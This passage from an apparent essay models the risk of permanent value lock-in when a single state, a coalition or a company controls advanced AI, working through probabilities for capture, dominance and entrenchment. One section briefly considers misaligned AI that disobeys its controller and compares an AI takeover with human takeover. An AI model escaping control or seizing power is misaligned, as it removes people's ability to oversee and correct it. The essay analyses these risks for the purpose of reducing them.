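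That half-point difference is far too small to justify choosing a coalition. The risk would range from 3.5 to 17.5 percent for the state if its chance of dominance is between 0.1 and 0.5, and from 5 to 15 percent for the coalition if its chance is between 0.2 and 0.6.

### Whether broad control leaves values open

When b falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the coalition gains a clear advantage because its risk depends more on what broad controllers do. A dominant coalition remains under broad control in 90 percent of cases, compared with 70 percent for the state. With b at 0.2, capture accounts for only 2.8 of the coalition's 10 percentage points of risk, and the other 7.2 come from members who fix values without any one of them seizing power. For the state, capture accounts for 6.3 of the 10.5 points.

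The two controllers are equally risky when b is about 0.23, and the coalition is riskier when b is higher. At 0.4, for example, the coalition's risk is 17.2 percent and the state's is 14.7 percent. Someone who expects democracies to entrench their values almost as readily as dictators do should worry more about a coalition's greater power than about a single state's greater risk of capture.

MacAskill thinks a dominant country or alliance would probably take measures to protect its position, which is some reason to doubt that b is very low. But a measure that protects a coalition's military lead needn't prevent its members from changing their views on, say, animal welfare. The coalition's amendment rules could determine whether b is closer to 0.05 or 0.2, so two coalitions with the same members could have very different risks.

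Rules against capture matter too. If the single state reduced its chance of capture to the coalition's 0.1, its risk would fall to 7.5 percent with b at 0.2, or to about 3.5 percent with b at 0.05. Both figures are lower than the coalition's because the state is less likely to dominate. With these inputs, the coalition's whole advantage comes from being harder to capture. With b at 0.05, the state would match the coalition's risk if it cut its chance of capture from 0.3 to about 0.16.

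### Capture before dominance

A small group might also seize a controller before it dominates anyone. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), a forum post by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar introducing their report, suggests that the best strategy for someone who wanted to rule the world might be to stage a coup in the country leading in AI and expand from there.

This makes it easy to choose too low a value for c. Suppose a state has a 30 percent chance of being captured. Its chance of dominating the world is 50 percent if captured, because its new ruler is determined to try, and about 21 percent if it remains democratic. The overall chance of dominance is still 30 percent, but a small group is already in charge in half of the cases where the state dominates. The correct value of c is therefore 0.5. With b at 0.2, using 0.5 instead of 0.3 for c raises the risk from 10.5 to 13.5 percent.

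The same could happen to a coalition if its strongest member were captured and then pushed the others aside. An estimate based only on how often democracies collapse would leave out this connection between a ruler's ambitions and the chance of dominance.

### Government takeovers and foreign rivals

The company looks safest in the table because its government would probably stop it from dominating, but that government might then take over the project. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 50 percent. After a takeover, the government has the same 0.3 chance of dominance as the single state in the table, but its chance of capture is 0.4 because officials are improvising. With b at 0.2, this adds 6 percentage points to the company's own 3, making the total 9 percent. Starting with a private company is then only slightly less risky than starting with a state project.

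The formula also leaves out anyone else who might dominate if the chosen controller doesn't. This could be a large omission, because an autocracy overtaking the democracies is one of the two largest routes in Torges's essay. Suppose a rival autocracy has a 10 percent chance of dominating if one democracy runs the project, but a 5 percent chance if a coalition does. A small group already controls the autocracy, so c is 1 and its chance of fixing values is 0.7. This adds 7 percentage points to the single state's risk and 3.5 to the coalition's. With b at 0.2, the total is 17.5 percent for the single state and 13.5 percent for the coalition, so the gap between them grows from half a point to four points.

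These numbers favour the coalition because they are based on the assumption that its extra resources help it stay ahead. If negotiations among its members delayed the project, the autocracy's chance could rise. If it rose to 11 percent, the coalition's total would be 17.7 percent, slightly worse than the single state's.

A democratic leader who feared losing to an autocracy might bring the leading AI company into the government's most secret work and exempt it from normal supervision. This would reduce the risk of a foreign takeover but make it easier for the leader and the company to seize power together. Readers need to know both effects to judge a proposal for such an alliance.

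### When the type of controller matters

If dominance is very unlikely, the choice of controller has little effect on this kind of lock-in. With a D of 0.03 for the state and 0.04 for the coalition, and the table's other values unchanged, both risks are about 1 percent when b is 0.2. When b is 0.05, the risk is 0.7 percent for the state and 0.5 percent for the coalition. Someone convinced that nuclear weapons and diffusion will always prevent dominance could reasonably choose between controllers on other grounds, such as competence at alignment.

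Capture also has no effect on the result if n and b are equal. If narrow and broad controllers each have a 50 percent chance of fixing their values, the state's risk is 15 percent and the coalition's is 20 percent. The entire difference comes from their chances of dominating. Two controllers with the same chance of dominance would be equally risky, even if one were a dictatorship. Both n and b could be high if competition or fear drove every dominant power to entrench itself, or low if moral reflection led nearly all of them to keep an open mind.

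The type of controller matters most when dominance is likely, one controller is much easier to capture than another, and narrow groups are much more likely than broad ones to fix values. Suppose the probability of dominance (D) is 0.8, and the probability that a dominant group would fix values is 0.9 for a narrow group (n) and 0.02 for a broad one (b). A controller with a 60 percent chance of capture then has a 44 percent risk of causing lock-in, while one with a 5 percent chance of capture has a 5 percent risk.

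### How bad the fixed values would be

The formula counts every lock-in equally, whether the controller guarantees free speech forever or tortures its enemies. A better comparison would weight each case by how much of the future's value it destroys. Suppose the future is worth 100 points, and lock-in by a narrow group destroys 80 of them while lock-in by a broad controller destroys 20. With b at 0.2, the expected loss is about 5.9 points for the single state and 3.7 for the coalition. The coalition is clearly better by this measure, although its total chance of lock-in is almost the same as the state's.

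*the value of moral diversity* models one reason narrow control could be so costly. In this model, most people are "easygoers", who compete for resources in the Milky Way and nearby galaxies. More distant resources stay cheap and go to two much smaller groups, "bodhisattvas" and "rivals". The future's value depends on the bodhisattvas' share of those resources. If B bodhisattvas and R rivals hold power, the fraction of the possible value that humanity achieves is:

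B / (R + B)

In one version, each group makes up one in 10,000 people. If chance alone decides who holds power, and distant resources produce nothing of value when neither group is among the powerholders, 25 powerholders achieve an average of only 0.25 percent of the possible value. The average rises to about 43 percent with 10,000 powerholders and almost 50 percent with a million, after which adding more people makes hardly any difference.

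By this measure, a single democracy whose citizens really share power does about as well as a coalition or the whole world, while control by 25 people loses nearly everything. The number of people needed depends on how rare the two groups are. If each group made up one in a million people, even 10,000 powerholders would achieve about 1 percent on average. The calculation also assumes that people with unusual values are as likely as anyone else to gain power, which may be badly wrong for a group that takes power in a coup.

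### Misaligned AI

Like Torges's estimate, the formula covers only cases in which AI obeys its controller. The controller could affect whether AI obeys, for example by slowing down for safety tests or by neglecting them to win a race. Suppose a single state has an 80 percent chance of solving alignment and a coalition has an 85 percent chance. With b at 0.2, the combined chance of misalignment or lock-in is 28.4 percent for the state and 23.5 percent for the coalition. The five-point difference in alignment matters much more than the half-point difference in lock-in. If the state's chance of solving alignment were instead five points higher than the coalition's, the state would be safer.

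Adding the two dangers together treats them as equally bad, which is disputable. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar refer to an earlier argument that one person taking over the world might be even worse than AI doing so. MacAskill suspects that most of his readers would expect an AI civilisation to be worse than one under human control. But he thinks human futures vary dramatically in value, so human control alone doesn't guarantee a good one.

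### Lock-in without a dominant power

If D is zero, the formula gives a risk of zero, which is too optimistic because individual countries could still lock in values within their own borders. According to *Extreme power concentration*, almost six billion people already live in countries without free and fair elections. If every current government made its rule permanent, most people would have no way to vote out their rulers, even if no country dominated the others.

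People could also lose influence without anyone seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they needed people to take part. As AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for workers, artists, advisers and even companions, that need could disappear. Organisations that kept people in important roles would lose to competitors that replaced people with AI.

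Governments might try to protect people's economic power, but companies that profited from replacing workers would have the money to influence politicians and public opinion. If they succeeded, they would become richer and more influential. Kulveit and colleagues think this process could end in an effectively irreversible loss of human control, even if AI improved only gradually and nobody coordinated it. Their argument shows how this could happen but doesn't establish how likely it is, and voters might notice early enough to stop it.

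Some proposals aim to reduce D itself. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, by Kokotajlo and five co-authors, recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040, publishing all AI research and letting dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Countries would also deliberately enter a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction", a counterpart of nuclear deterrence for AI hardware. The formula would give this plan a very low risk, since no project could easily get far ahead. But competition among dozens of companies could also cause AI to replace people faster, which Kulveit and colleagues fear. The long delay would give governments time to prevent this, if they used it to protect people's influence as well as to make AI safe.
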